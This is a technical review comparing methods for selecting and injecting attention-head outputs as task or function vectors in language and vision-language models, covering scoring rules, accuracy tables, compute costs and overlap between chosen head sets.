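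Before each block, a transformer normalises the residual-stream vector $x$ by dividing it by its overall size. Rescaling $x$ therefore leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so input times gradient, summed over all of $x$, is exactly zero, however important $x$ is to the answer. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. It also has a rule for products. If $z = Av$, input times gradient gives $Av$ for $A$ and $Av$ again for $v$, which adds up to twice $z$, so AttnLRP halves both. The rules change only the backward pass and take five lines of code.

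Next, Pham and colleagues mark the words without which an instruction would no longer define its task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". If $F$ is the set of marked positions and $R(A^{\ell j}_{ik})$ is the relevance of the attention that a head pays from the last token $i$ to position $k$, the head's score is

$$\rho_{\ell j} = \sum_{k \in F} \max\left(R(A^{\ell j}_{ik}),\, 0\right)$$

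A head scores well only if it attends directly to the marked words and doing so supports the correct answer, so this score is not an estimate of the AIE.

They tested the ranking on 47 tasks in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. For each model, they chose one set of 20 heads for all tasks, averaged each head's output over prompts with instructions, and injected the averages into prompts that held only the query. Heads chosen by LRP gave higher accuracy than heads chosen by AIE in every model and with both injection methods, by up to 19.4 percentage points. In the smallest model, only the LRP heads worked to any meaningful degree on tasks that involve capitalising or translating words.

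Pham and colleagues suggest that LRP does better because it accounts for interactions between components. This explanation has some merit, because LRP scores heads on prompts that state the task. On such a prompt, heads A and B from the invented example would both already be active, and removing A would cut the probability from 0.70 to 0.11, so a score computed on that prompt can detect both heads.

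But when Pham and colleagues chose a separate set of heads for each task, AIE selection did about as well as LRP. Interactions between heads matter just as much within one task, so they can't easily explain why LRP leads only when tasks share a set. LRP more likely leads there because the AIE is averaged over tasks, which can exclude a head that matters for only one of them, such as translation. Pham and colleagues also didn't compare LRP with attribution patching, so it is unclear how much LRP's special backward rules contribute.

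The gain in speed is much clearer. On one graphics card, the numbers of prompts scored per minute were as follows.

| Model | AIE | LRP | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.57 | 1,542 | 337 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.63 | 1,308 | 803 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.96 | 1,168 | 394 times |

By our arithmetic, scoring 25 prompts for each of 47 tasks in the 8-billion-parameter Llama at these rates would take about 12 hours with the AIE and under a minute with LRP. That leaves out the time to mark the task words in five instructions per task, which Pham and colleagues did by hand. It is also unclear what to mark when a prompt consists of demonstrations and no word names the task, so LRP's success with instructions may not carry over to in-context learning from examples.

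### Heads that change when demonstrations are added

The first-order estimate multiplies the change in a head's output by the answer's sensitivity to that change. Ma and colleagues drop the second factor and choose heads by the size of the change alone. Their method, Sensitivity-aware Task Vector insertion (STV), runs a query $q_t$ once by itself and once with four demonstrations in front of it, a prompt they call $c_t$. A head's score is the average distance between its two outputs before projection:

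$$s_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| r_{\ell j}(c_t) - r_{\ell j}(q_t) \right\|_2$$

STV keeps the 64 heads with the highest scores. It collects each chosen head's outputs on many prompts with demonstrations, groups them into 16 clusters, and stores the centre of each cluster. It then uses REINFORCE on labelled examples to learn which of the 16 centres to insert for each head. On new queries, it replaces each chosen head's output with the most probable centre for that head.

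MTV does the reverse, fixing each head's value at the mean and searching for the locations. Ma and colleagues object that averaging loses detail. If a head writes one kind of vector for questions about colours and another for questions about brand names, the mean lies between them and may not work well for either kind of question.

They compared the methods on two image-and-text models, using VizWiz, OK-VQA and three sets of images to classify.

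| Model and method | VizWiz | OK-VQA | Textures | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, no vector | 35.2% | 57.8% | 55.1% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen-VL, MTV | 45.6% | 60.5% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-VL, STV | 58.3% | 61.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Idefics2, no vector | 31.3% | 52.4% | 88.7% | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Idefics2, MTV | 52.5% | 53.0% | 89.1% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| Idefics2, STV | 60.6% | 54.1% | 92.5% | 86.7% | 90.2% |

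STV is ahead in all ten comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points on Qwen-VL and 3.2 on Idefics2. (These averages are calculated from the table's columns. Ma and colleagues report 3.2 and 2.4, which do not match their own results.) The two VizWiz gains are large, and the other eight range from 0.4 to 4.0 points. MTV may also be able to score higher than it does in the table. In Huang and colleagues' own tests with Qwen-VL, it matched STV's score on OK-VQA and came within two points of it on VizWiz when given more demonstrations per prompt.

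STV changes both the locations and the values, so these totals do not measure how good its choice of heads is. An ablation on VizWiz comes closer, with Qwen-VL's accuracy rising from 35.2 to 49.2 per cent when vectors were inserted at the most sensitive heads. Choosing among clusters added the other 9.1 points. The first step alone therefore beat MTV's full search by 3.6 points, though only for one model on one dataset. The ablation also varied the number of sensitive heads, and accuracy fell sharply beyond 300, but it did not compare them with an equal number of random heads.

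The ranking seems more stable than MTV's masks, since the same heads stood out whether Ma and colleagues used 100 samples or 500. But the sensitive heads differed between tasks and models, so each new task needs its own ranking.

Even so, a large change is not necessarily useful. Adding demonstrations makes the prompt longer, moves the query to a later position and introduces a repeated format, and a head might respond strongly to any of these. The score also measures outputs before the projection $W_O$, which can shrink a large change to almost nothing. STV's second stage partly compensates by testing the inserted values against correct answers. But each of the 64 heads must receive one of its 16 stored vectors, so the method cannot leave a badly chosen head unchanged.

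Labelled answers could also be used for fine-tuning. On Qwen-VL, STV beat LoRA by 14.0 points on VizWiz and 4.2 on OK-VQA. Fine-tuning all the model's parameters gave 62.0 per cent on VizWiz, better than STV, but 25.1 per cent on OK-VQA, far below the unmodified model.

### Heads that depart from a corpus average

STV compares a head's output with its output on a bare query. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compare it with what the head would be expected to write in ordinary text. Their few-shot prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", so they need the head's typical output at a colon. From a large sample of web text they estimate $P_{:k}$, the average attention that the head pays from a colon to tokens of type $k$ (one entry in the vocabulary), and $\mu_k$, the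 average vector it reads from tokens of that type. The expected output is

$$\hat z = \sum_k P_{:k}\, \mu_k$$

and the head's score for task $t$ is the length of the difference between its mean output on task prompts and this baseline:

$$\left\| \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat z_{\ell j} \right\|$$

An invented example shows the purpose of the subtraction. Suppose that one head writes $(5, 0)$ at nearly every colon and $(5, 1)$ on antonym prompts, while another normally writes almost nothing and writes $(2, 1)$ on antonym prompts. The first head's output on antonym prompts is more than twice as long, so ranking by raw length would pick it. But that output differs from the head's usual output by only 1, compared with about 2.2 for the second head, so ranking by deviation picks the second.

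For each task, Adler and colleagues ranked Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads by deviation and, separately, by an AIE computed for that task alone, and took the top ten from each ranking. To check their AIE, they ran the same procedure on GPT-J, where it recovered seven or eight of Todd and colleagues' ten heads on each of three tasks. They built the vector in two ways, by summing either the chosen heads' mean outputs or their deviations from the baseline. The table gives accuracy on 120 zero-shot queries per task, with margins of error of 3 to 9 points.

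| Task | AIE heads, mean outputs | AIE heads, deviations | Deviation heads, mean outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tenses | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English-French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Average (our arithmetic) | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

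Adler and colleagues describe the two selections as comparable, which is fair for the average scores of the two complete methods, 38 per cent for AIE heads with mean outputs and 39 per cent for deviation heads with deviations. But the selections perform very differently on individual tasks. The deviation heads fail completely on capitals and currencies, whichever vector they supply, while the AIE heads do poorly on translation. When both selections use deviations, the AIE heads score much higher on average, 58 per cent to 39.

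The failure on capitals is unsurprising, since the score ignores the answer. The ten heads do something unusual on those prompts, but adding their outputs to a new prompt does not make the model name a capital. A researcher would need labelled queries to discover this, but only a few. On GPT-J, the two selections gave about equal accuracy on every task tested.

Adler and colleagues also argue that their selection works because they subtract the baseline. The capitals task is a poor test of that claim in Gemma, because accuracy is only 1 per cent even with the subtraction. The evidence that subtraction improves the vector is better. With the AIE heads, subtraction raised or preserved accuracy on all six tasks. In GPT-2 small, the deviation vector made the model name a capital city on all 120 queries, though almost never the right one, while the plain mean outputs never made it name a capital.

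### What each method costs

The totals below are our arithmetic from the reported settings, and they leave out the runs needed to collect mean outputs.

| Method | Calculation | Passes through the model | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIE, GPT-J | 448 heads × 25 prompts × 18 tasks | 201,600 forward | All tasks |
| Gradient estimate of the AIE, GPT-J | 25 prompts × 18 tasks | 450 forward, 450 backward | All tasks |
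| Visual task vectors | 600 steps × 320 runs | 192,000 forward | One task |
| MTV | 100 examples × 32 masks | 3,200 forward | One task |
| STV, choice of heads only | 100 queries × 2 prompts | 200 forward | One task |
| LTV, GPT-J | 120,000 steps × 256 prompts | About 31 million forward, as many backward | One task |

The LTV figure uses the larger of the two batch sizes that Saglam and colleagues report, and the smaller one would reduce it to about 4 million. STV's 200 passes and the 88 seconds that Ma and colleagues report cover the ranking but not the search for values that follows.

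The deviation score takes more computation than the AIE for a single task, and saves computation only when one baseline serves many tasks. Adler and colleagues present it as needing far less because it takes one forward pass per task prompt, but the baseline comes from 1.5 to 2 million tokens of text, or roughly 3,000 to 4,000 inputs of 512 tokens. Their AIE for one task in Gemma-2-2B took 2,080 short runs (208 heads × 10 corrupted prompts). For GPT-J they used a simpler baseline, the head's average output at colons in the corpus.

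A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the gradient estimate for GPT-J takes about as much compute as 1,350 forward passes, around 150 times less than the exact AIE. The saving is larger for models with more heads. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has more than eleven times as many heads as GPT-J, so an exact AIE on the same 450 corrupted prompts would take 2.3 million runs of a much larger network, while the gradient estimate would still take 450 forward and 450 backward passes.

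## Whether the choice of heads or the injection brings the gain

Rankings, learned weights and joint searches are ways of deciding which heads to use and how strongly. But the methods built on them also differ in how they put the stored outputs back into the model, so a better choice of heads may not be the reason one method beats another.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

Unlike the function vector, LTV learns its weights, trains on correct answers and adds a vector at every layer. The weights come from the training, so those two differences are hard to separate, but the place of injection can vary independently of both. Either way of setting the weights can be paired with either way of injecting, which makes four combinations. Saglam and colleagues compared two of them.

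MTV differs from the function vector in its mask and in replacing the heads' outputs. The two methods differ less in the number of demonstrations they take their values from. Todd and colleagues averaged the function vector over 100 prompts of ten demonstrations each, or 1,000 demonstrations per task, while Huang and colleagues used 400 for MTV in their main question-answering tests.

Adler et al. and Pham et al. kept the heads the same and changed only how they injected the heads' outputs back into the model. The table shows how the methods compare.

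| | One summed vector at one layer | Each head's output at its own layer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | FV, and the summed versions in Adler and colleagues and Pham and colleagues | The per-head versions in the same two papers, MTV, visual task vectors |
| Learned weights | Empty | LTV, SITE |

MTV and visual task vectors count as equally weighted because every head in the mask receives its stored output at full strength, although both methods select those heads through a search against correct answers. SITE learns fractional weights, but they end up close to zero or one.

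None of these methods learns weights for a single sum. Saglam and colleagues argue for keeping the layers separate. The residual stream already contains the outputs of earlier heads, so adding them again could be redundant, and adding the outputs of later heads would supply information before the model normally computes it. They also considered learning a separate weight for every head at every receiving layer, but rejected this as too demanding. In GPT-J it would take 28 × 448 = 12,544 weights, far fewer than the 196,608 parameters they trained with LoRA in the much smaller GPT-2. Learning weights for a single sum would take only 448, the same number as LTV.

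### What moving an output to another layer does

GPT-J's ten mediation heads are in layers 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 24, and Todd and colleagues add the sum of the heads' outputs at layer 9. Six outputs therefore enter the residual stream earlier than the model would produce them, one of them by 15 layers, and two enter one layer late.

Take just two of these heads, A in layer 8 and B in layer 15. The single sum changes the residual stream once:

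$$h_9 \leftarrow h_9 + \bar a_A + \bar a_B$$

Injection at the heads' own layers changes it twice:

$$h_8 \leftarrow h_8 + \bar a_A, \qquad h_{15} \leftarrow h_{15} + \bar a_B$$

The residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it. If the additions did not change the outputs of the layers in between, both procedures would leave the same total, $\bar a_A + \bar a_B$, in the stream after layer 15. Any difference in the answer must come from how the additions change those layers' outputs.

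Separate injections give layers 10 to 15 only A's output, as in an ordinary run with demonstrations, whereas the single sum also gives them B's output before B has run. B's mean also comes from runs in which A had already written its output, so the two stored outputs are compatible. However, B now reads a stream that contains A's output and may write some task content of its own in response. If that content amounts to 0.4 of B's mean, adding the whole mean brings the total to 1.4 times the mean.

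This doesn't show which procedure should work better. A vector added early has more layers left to act on it, and function vectors lose nearly all their effect when added in the last layers. The output of the head in layer 24 might therefore help more when added at layer 9 than at layer 24, where only three layers remain.

### The same heads, summed or left in place

In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues either added the sum of the ten vectors at one layer or added each vector at its own layer, at ten times its original size. They compared the two procedures in 72 matched pairs, covering six tasks, three splits of the data, two selections of heads (AIE and deviation) and two kinds of value (mean outputs and deviations). Accuracy averaged 57.0 per cent with separate injection and 44.2 per cent with the sum.

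The table gives the results for the two complete methods, AIE heads with mean outputs and deviation heads with deviations.

| Task | AIE method, summed | AIE method, own layers | Deviation method, summed | Deviation method, own layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Capitals | 91% | 90% | 1% | 19% |
| Past tenses | 47% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Country to language | 27% | 27% | 37% | 60% |
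| Country to currency | 7% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| English-French | 0% | 3% | 26% | 71% |
| Average (our arithmetic) | 38% | 55% | 39% | 54% |

The AIE columns come closest to the original function vector, and separate injection adds 17 points to their average. Nearly all of that gain comes from antonyms, past tenses and currencies. Adler and colleagues call separate injection uniformly stronger, which slightly overstates the result. It raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of task, heads and values, made no difference in three and lowered it in four, by up to eight points. Their significance test (p < 0.0001) also treats the 72 pairs as independent, although the pairs share tasks and queries. Still, the average improved on all six tasks, so it is believable that separate injection generally helps.

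The injection procedure hardly affected which selection of heads did better. With both procedures, the AIE heads did better on capitals and currencies, the deviation heads did better on past tenses and translation, and the two tied on antonyms. Only the country-to-language result changed. The deviation heads did better there with separate injection, but the two selections tied with the sum.

Conclusions about the values were less stable. With the AIE heads, using deviations instead of mean outputs gained 20.0 points when the values were summed and 10.6 when they were injected separately, so about half of the apparent benefit depended on the injection procedure. With the deviation heads, using deviations lost 3.6 points when the values were summed and gained 1.8 when they were injected separately, though that gain was not statistically significant.

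On any single task, the choice of heads mattered more than the place of injection. When deviations were injected at their own layers, switching from one selection of heads to the other changed a task's accuracy by an average of 39 points, up or down. Switching between the sum and separate injection changed it by 12 points with the AIE heads and 16 with the deviation heads. Separate injection usually helped, though, while the better selection varied from task to task. Changing the injection did not help when the selected heads did not represent the task, as with currencies, where the deviation heads scored zero under both procedures.

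It is less clear why the sum does worse. The AIE heads lost 12.5 points from summing and the deviation heads lost 13.0. The AIE heads are in layers 12 to 15 and the deviation heads in layers 6 to 9, so by Adler and colleagues' account the AIE heads were much further from the layer of the sum. If the distance moved caused the loss, the AIE heads should have lost more.

The difference could also come from the strength of the injection. A sum adds the whole vector at once, whereas separate injection adds it over several layers. Adler and colleagues chose one layer and one scale for the sum from a single sweep and used them for every method. Some combinations may have needed a different layer or scale, which may explain part of the 12.8-point gap.

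### Distributed function vectors

Pham and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching each model for the best layer at which to inject the sum. They compared the usual sum with what they call a distributed function vector, which puts each head's average output back at that head.

The distributed version was more accurate in all three models, whether they chose the heads by AIE or by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points. They plot each model's accuracies without giving the numbers, and they mention no scaling factor. The result still adds to Adler and colleagues' evidence, because the sum was less accurate even though its layer was tuned.

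In the same experiment, choosing heads by LRP instead of AIE gained up to 19.4 points, so the largest effects of selection and injection were similar in size. Pham and colleagues also give an example that combines both changes. With a function vector for English-Spanish translation summed from AIE heads, Llama 3.2 3B answered in English after "I love Yellowstone National Park". With the distributed version and LRP heads, it switched to Spanish after two words. The two changes together worked better in this example, but either one could have been responsible.

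They suggest that distributed injection works better because the model's knowledge of a task is spread over many places. That is plausible, but the gain could also come from replacing heads' outputs rather than adding to them. They write both of "reinjecting" the averages and of "patching" them, and patching usually means replacing a head's output. If the distributed version replaces outputs while the sum is added, the comparison changes both where the averages are injected and how.

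How answers are scored also matters when gains are moderate. On antonyms, the distributed version with LRP heads failed on 41 queries, but in 17 the model gave a synonym of the expected word, such as "bad" instead of "evil". In most of those 17, the expected word ranked second. An injection procedure can therefore raise measured accuracy by changing which of two good answers ranks first.

### Adding and replacing

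Suppose that a head writes some general content $g$ on ordinary prompts and $g + t$ on prompts that demonstrate a task. Its mean output is then $g + t$. On a zero-shot prompt, where the head writes $g$, the possible results are

$$\text{add the mean:} \quad g + (g + t) = 2g + t$$
$$\text{replace with the mean:} \quad g + t$$
$$\text{add the deviation:} \quad g + t$$

Adding the mean doubles the general content, and replacing leaves it at its normal level. Scaling makes the difference larger. At the scale of ten that Adler and colleagues use, adding the mean gives $11g + 10t$, while adding the deviation gives $g + 10t$.

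On a corrupted prompt, the head may also write some misleading content $u$. Adding the mean then gives $2g + t + u$, while replacing still gives $g + t$. Replacement should therefore help most when the demonstrations in the prompt are wrong. When the head carries information about the query, replacement does some harm by overwriting that information with an average over other queries, while adding preserves it.

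The AIE scores heads by replacing their outputs, so it would be more natural to use the ranking to replace the outputs of the top heads in place than to add the sum of those outputs elsewhere.

No one seems to have compared adding with replacing while holding the heads, values and layers fixed. The nearest evidence is from Adler and colleagues, who compared adding heads' mean outputs with adding their deviations from the corpus average. If a head's output on a zero-shot prompt is close to that average, adding its deviation at its own layer has much the same effect as replacing its output, apart from the scale. Adding deviations scored 10.6 points higher than adding means with the AIE heads, but almost no higher with the deviation heads. So replacement may well help some sets of heads by keeping general content at its normal level, but this evidence is indirect.

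### How much of LTV's lead this could explain

Without demonstrations in the prompt, LTV averages 16.7 points more than the function vector over 15 tasks in GPT-J. Separate injection alone gained 17 points for the AIE heads in Gemma, so it could account for LTV's whole lead if the effect carries over to GPT-J and these tasks.

Both sets of experiments include antonyms and English-French translation. On antonyms, separate injection gained 22 points in Gemma, and LTV leads the function vector by 18 in GPT-J. On translation, separate injection gained three points, while LTV leads by 30. Injection may well explain LTV's lead on antonyms, but it probably doesn't explain the lead on translation. The comparison is rough, because Gemma's AIE heads barely carried the translation task, whereas the function vector had some success with it in GPT-J.

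In-context vectors also differ from layer to layer but need no training, so they offer another estimate of the effect of using many layers. Without demonstrations in the prompt, they average 6.6 points more than the function vector, about two-fifths of LTV's lead. With five demonstrations, they lead by only 1.9 points and LTV by 12.3. But in-context vectors are also injected at every token position and do not come from individual heads, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layers.

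Using many layers isn't enough to improve the model, since in-context vectors do so and made it worse in the regression experiments. Spreading the function vector over three layers improved its results, which Saglam and colleagues attribute to a more even effect on the activations, but it still performed much worse than LTV.

Training on correct answers is another possible explanation for the gain. Fu and colleagues got a large gain in Qwen3-VL by training a summed vector that they still injected at one place, although their training had more freedom than LTV's. Injection probably explains a substantial part of LTV's lead on zero-shot prompts and less of its lead elsewhere, but the published results don't allow a more exact estimate.

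### How much of MTV's lead this could explain

In Huang and colleagues' tests with Qwen-VL, MTV beats the function vector by 9.2 points on VizWiz and 3.0 on OK-VQA. Both gains are within the range that separate injection has produced in language models. However, Huang and colleagues' version of visual task vectors also replaces outputs in place, and it did no better than the function vector. In-place replacement evidently does not bring the gain by itself but also needs suitable heads or values, which this baseline may have lacked.

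In another experiment, they kept the injection procedure and changed the mask. In VILA, MTV raised accuracy on OK-VQA from 32.8 to 40.6 per cent with a mask found for that task, and to 38.3 per cent with a mask found on VizWiz. Fitting the mask to the exact task therefore accounted for only 2.3 of the 7.8 points gained. However, both datasets consist of questions about photographs, and a mask from a less similar task might have done much worse.

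Results from language models suggest a larger role for the choice of heads. In Park and colleagues' tests on 57 tasks, MTV scored 40 points more than the function vector, over twice the average gain from separate injection in either of Adler and colleagues' sets of heads. SITE did even better with in-place replacement, but the same procedure hurt performance when applied to the heads SITE had left out. These results suggest that in-place replacement explains part of MTV's lead and the search for heads explains much of the rest.

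### The missing experiment

The most useful test would inject the mediation heads' outputs at their own layers, with equal weights, on the same tasks as LTV and MTV. For LTV, these are the 15 word tasks in GPT-J. GPT-J's ten mediation heads are already known, so the test needs only their mean outputs for each task and a single scale, chosen on separate queries. The scale and layer of the summed version should also be tuned on those queries.

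If the separate injections averaged close to LTV's 41.2 per cent on zero-shot prompts, the learned weights would be adding little. If they stayed near the function vector's 24.5 per cent, the gain would come from the weights and their training. Training 448 weights for one sum added at layer 9 would fill the table's empty cell and show whether learned weights help without the change of layer.

The same test for MTV would replace the outputs of the mediation heads with MTV's many-shot mean outputs on VizWiz and OK-VQA, using as many heads as MTV's mask contains. A second run could add the means to the heads' current outputs instead of replacing them. With the values and layers fixed, the first run would measure what the search for a mask contributes, and the second would measure what removing the heads' own outputs contributes.

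## Which heads are chosen and how far the methods agree

On single tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the choice of heads affected accuracy more than the place of injection did. The methods choose very different heads, except that exact and gradient-based versions of the average indirect effect (AIE) select mostly the same ones. Other scores often favour layers near those the AIE favours, but may share only a few heads with it. The published results for LTV do not allow a comparison.

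### The weights that LTV learns

LTV gives every head a weight, so it has no chosen set. The learned weights lay between −3 and 3 across tasks. Saglam and colleagues plotted them as heatmaps and saw no meaningful pattern, though they suggest that any structure may be too subtle to see.

The range is no evidence of learning. Each weight starts as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and such a draw is larger than 3 in size with a probability of 0.0027. Among GPT-J's 448 weights, the expected number outside the interval before any training is

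$$448 \times 0.0027 \approx 1.2$$

and about three draws in ten would have none. For the 96 weights of the small GPT-2, the expected number is only 0.26. A heatmap of untrained weights would therefore fit the description about as well. If the interval held exactly on all 15 word tasks, and each run had its own random start, training would probably have pulled some weights inwards, since about 18 of the 6,720 starting weights should fall outside. But a range read from heatmaps is likely to be approximate, and the runs may have shared a random seed.

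The lack of a pattern is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the regression runs used the learning rate in the appendix, their weights barely moved from their random starting values. The final heatmap would be almost entirely noise even if the changes formed a perfect pattern. On word tasks, 120,000 steps at that rate could move a weight by as much as 6, although early stopping may have ended some runs much sooner.

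Plotting the change in each weight instead of its final value would remove this noise. Multiplying each weight by the length of the head's mean output would also help. A weight of 3 on an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 1 on an output of length 5 contributes 5, yet the first looks more important on a heatmap of the weights.

Saglam and colleagues do not compare the LTV weights across random seeds or with AIE scores. The 2026 comparisons of head selections by Adler and colleagues and in *Causality ≠ Invariance* do not include LTV. So it is unclear whether two runs of LTV would give large weights to the same heads, or to the heads in the mediation set.

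### The heads found by joint search

REINFORCE produces a definite set of heads. In Hojel and colleagues' image model, the last eight layers accounted for almost all of the segmentation result, so most of the useful positions for that task are probably late in the network. But their masks switch a head on for some groups of tokens and off for others, so they are hard to compare with a mediation set that acts only at the last token.

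For MTV, the evidence about which heads matter comes from transfer between tasks. On OK-VQA, VILA gained about 70 per cent as much from heads found on VizWiz as from heads found on OK-VQA itself.

The result does not show that the two datasets depend on the same heads, because different sets of heads may work on the same task. Ma and colleagues report that repeated MTV searches choose inconsistent heads. Even a large overlap could be due to chance, because MTV does not limit the size of its mask. In a model with 1,000 heads, two random masks of 500 heads each would share about 250. A better test would count the shared heads, compare that number with the overlap expected by chance, and include a mask from an unrelated task.

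### Overlap with the mediation set

Overlap is easier to judge when each method picks a fixed number of heads. If two methods each choose $k$ of a model's $N$ heads at random, they share $k^2/N$ heads on average. For ten of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads this is

$$\frac{10^2}{208} \approx 0.5$$

The table compares several selections with sets chosen by AIE or by a very similar exact score. The last column is calculated from the formula.

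| Selection compared | Model | Heads in each set | Heads shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIE for one task, with Todd and colleagues' set | GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 7, 8 and 7 (antonyms, capitals, past tenses) | 0.2 |
| Deviation from corpus average, with Todd and colleagues' set | GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 7, 5 and 4 (same tasks) | 0.2 |
| Deviation from corpus average, with AIE for one task | Gemma-2-2B | 10 of 208 | 2 or 3 on each of six tasks | 0.5 |
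| Gradient estimate, with exact effect | Llama 3.1 70B | 20 of 5,120 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Stability across formats, with AIE | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Stability across formats, with AIE | Llama 3.1 70B | 20 of 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stability across formats, with AIE | Qwen2.5 7B | 20 of 784 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stability across formats, with AIE | Qwen2.5 72B | 20 of 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first row compares the AIE averaged over many tasks, as Todd and colleagues computed it, with the AIE computed separately for each task, as Adler and colleagues did. On antonyms, the top five heads were the same. Averaging over tasks therefore makes little difference to which heads are chosen for these three tasks, and sampling noise may explain some of the remaining difference.

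Deviation measures how far a head's output on task prompts departs from its average in ordinary text. The heads it selects agree fairly well with those selected by the AIE in GPT-J, but poorly in Gemma. Noise in the deviation ranking does not explain the poor agreement, because when Adler and colleagues repeated the ranking in Gemma on different example prompts, seven to ten of the ten heads stayed the same. The AIE ranked the same layer 14 head first on all six tasks, while the deviation heads were in earlier layers and varied more between tasks.

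The AIE ranking may be the noisier of the two. Adler and colleagues computed it only once per task, using ten corrupted prompts. On those prompts, Gemma already gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.35 for antonyms and 0.28 for currencies, compared with 0.04 for translation. If a model can guess the answer from the query, heads have less room to raise the answer's probability, and the differences between them become smaller.

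The deviation score also picks up heads that do something unusual without carrying a task. Adler and colleagues applied a version of it to GPT-2 small using ordinary web text. The top 20 heads included three induction heads and five heads known to copy names, but four of the top five mainly wrote the absolute position of a token. Heads that attend to the previous token ranked near the bottom because their average behaviour is easy to predict from corpus statistics. Induction heads depend on information from these heads, so a head can score low and still be necessary for in-context learning.

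Accuracy provides only indirect evidence of how much Pham and colleagues' relevance-based sets overlap with AIE sets. The relevance-based heads did better than the same number of AIE heads in otherwise identical tests, so the two sets must differ, but the gain could come from replacing a few heads or most of them.

### Heads that respond alike across prompt formats

The smallest overlaps in the table come from a score that rewards stability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* covers seven relations, such as antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. To score a head, the paper computes the cosine similarity between the head's outputs on every pair of prompts, then measures how well the ranking of these similarities matches a list with a 1 for pairs that share a relation and a 0 for all others.

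Suppose one prompt shows antonyms in open questions, another shows antonyms in multiple-choice questions, and a third shows plurals in open questions. A head scores well if its outputs have a similarity of 0.8 on the two antonym prompts and 0.2 on the other pairs. If the high similarity is between the two open-question prompts, the head is responding to the format and scores badly. Such a head could still have a high AIE, because the AIE measures only how much the head's mean output raises the probability of the correct answer.

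Beyond the top 20, the two rankings overlap more. The top 100 share 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B (chance would give about 10), 6 in Llama 3.1 70B (about 2), 39 in Qwen2.5 7B (about 13) and 13 in Qwen2.5 72B (about 2). All four overlaps are about three times the chance level or more. But both rankings favour similar layers, and drawing heads at random from the same third of the network would by itself triple the expected overlap. Most AIE scores are also near zero, so the order of heads further down that ranking means little. The claim that the two sets are distinct is strongest for the top 20.

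Differences in prompt format do not seem to explain the result. The AIE ranking already used all three formats, and another test that placed outputs from one format into prompts of another again picked out the high-AIE heads and missed the stable ones.

Vectors from the two sets of heads also steer the model differently. In one test, each prompt mixed antonym examples with English-French translations, and the vector was supposed to make the model give the antonym. Before steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2 per cent to "sweet". Vectors taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points with the AIE heads and 49 with the stable heads. With vectors taken from multiple-choice questions, the stable heads still raised it by 35 points, but the AIE heads mainly raised the probability of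 an opening bracket, by 53 points.

The AIE heads therefore steer better when the format stays the same, while steering with the stable heads is more consistent when it changes. But the stable heads had very little effect on zero-shot prompts, so the AIE heads would still be the better choice for replacing demonstrations.

### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides heads by their role in classification. Task-recognition heads promote the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Task-learning heads favour the label that fits the query.

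Both scores use the model's output vectors. For each token $y$, the model has a vector $u_y$, and the token becomes more likely when the final residual stream points in that direction. If $a$ is a head's output at the last token, its recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors, $\|\mathrm{Proj}\,a\|$. The learning score divides the head's average preference for the correct label $y^*$ over the other labels by that length:

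$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \ne y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\|\mathrm{Proj}\,a\|}$$

Suppose that "positive" has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and "negative" has $(0, 1, 0)$, and that the review is positive. A head that writes $(3, 3, 1)$ has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ and a learning score of 0, since it promotes both labels equally. A head that writes $(1, -1, 4)$ has a recognition score of only 1.4 but a learning score of $2/1.4 \approx 1.4$, the highest possible here. The learning score ignores size, so a head that writes $(0.01, -0.01, 4)$ would score just as well, even though it hardly affects the answer.

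Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked on average about 20 per cent of the way down the list for recognition and 50 per cent of the way down for learning. Heads picked at random would also average 50 per cent, so induction heads show no particular tendency to be learning heads.

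Yang and colleagues connect this with Yin and Steinhardt's study, which they say found a strong overlap between induction heads and heads with a high AIE. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two rankings are correlated, but the top heads in each overlapped little or not at all. Heads with a high AIE may well tend to be recognition heads, but a chain of correlations measured in different models is much weaker evidence for this than a count of shared heads would be.

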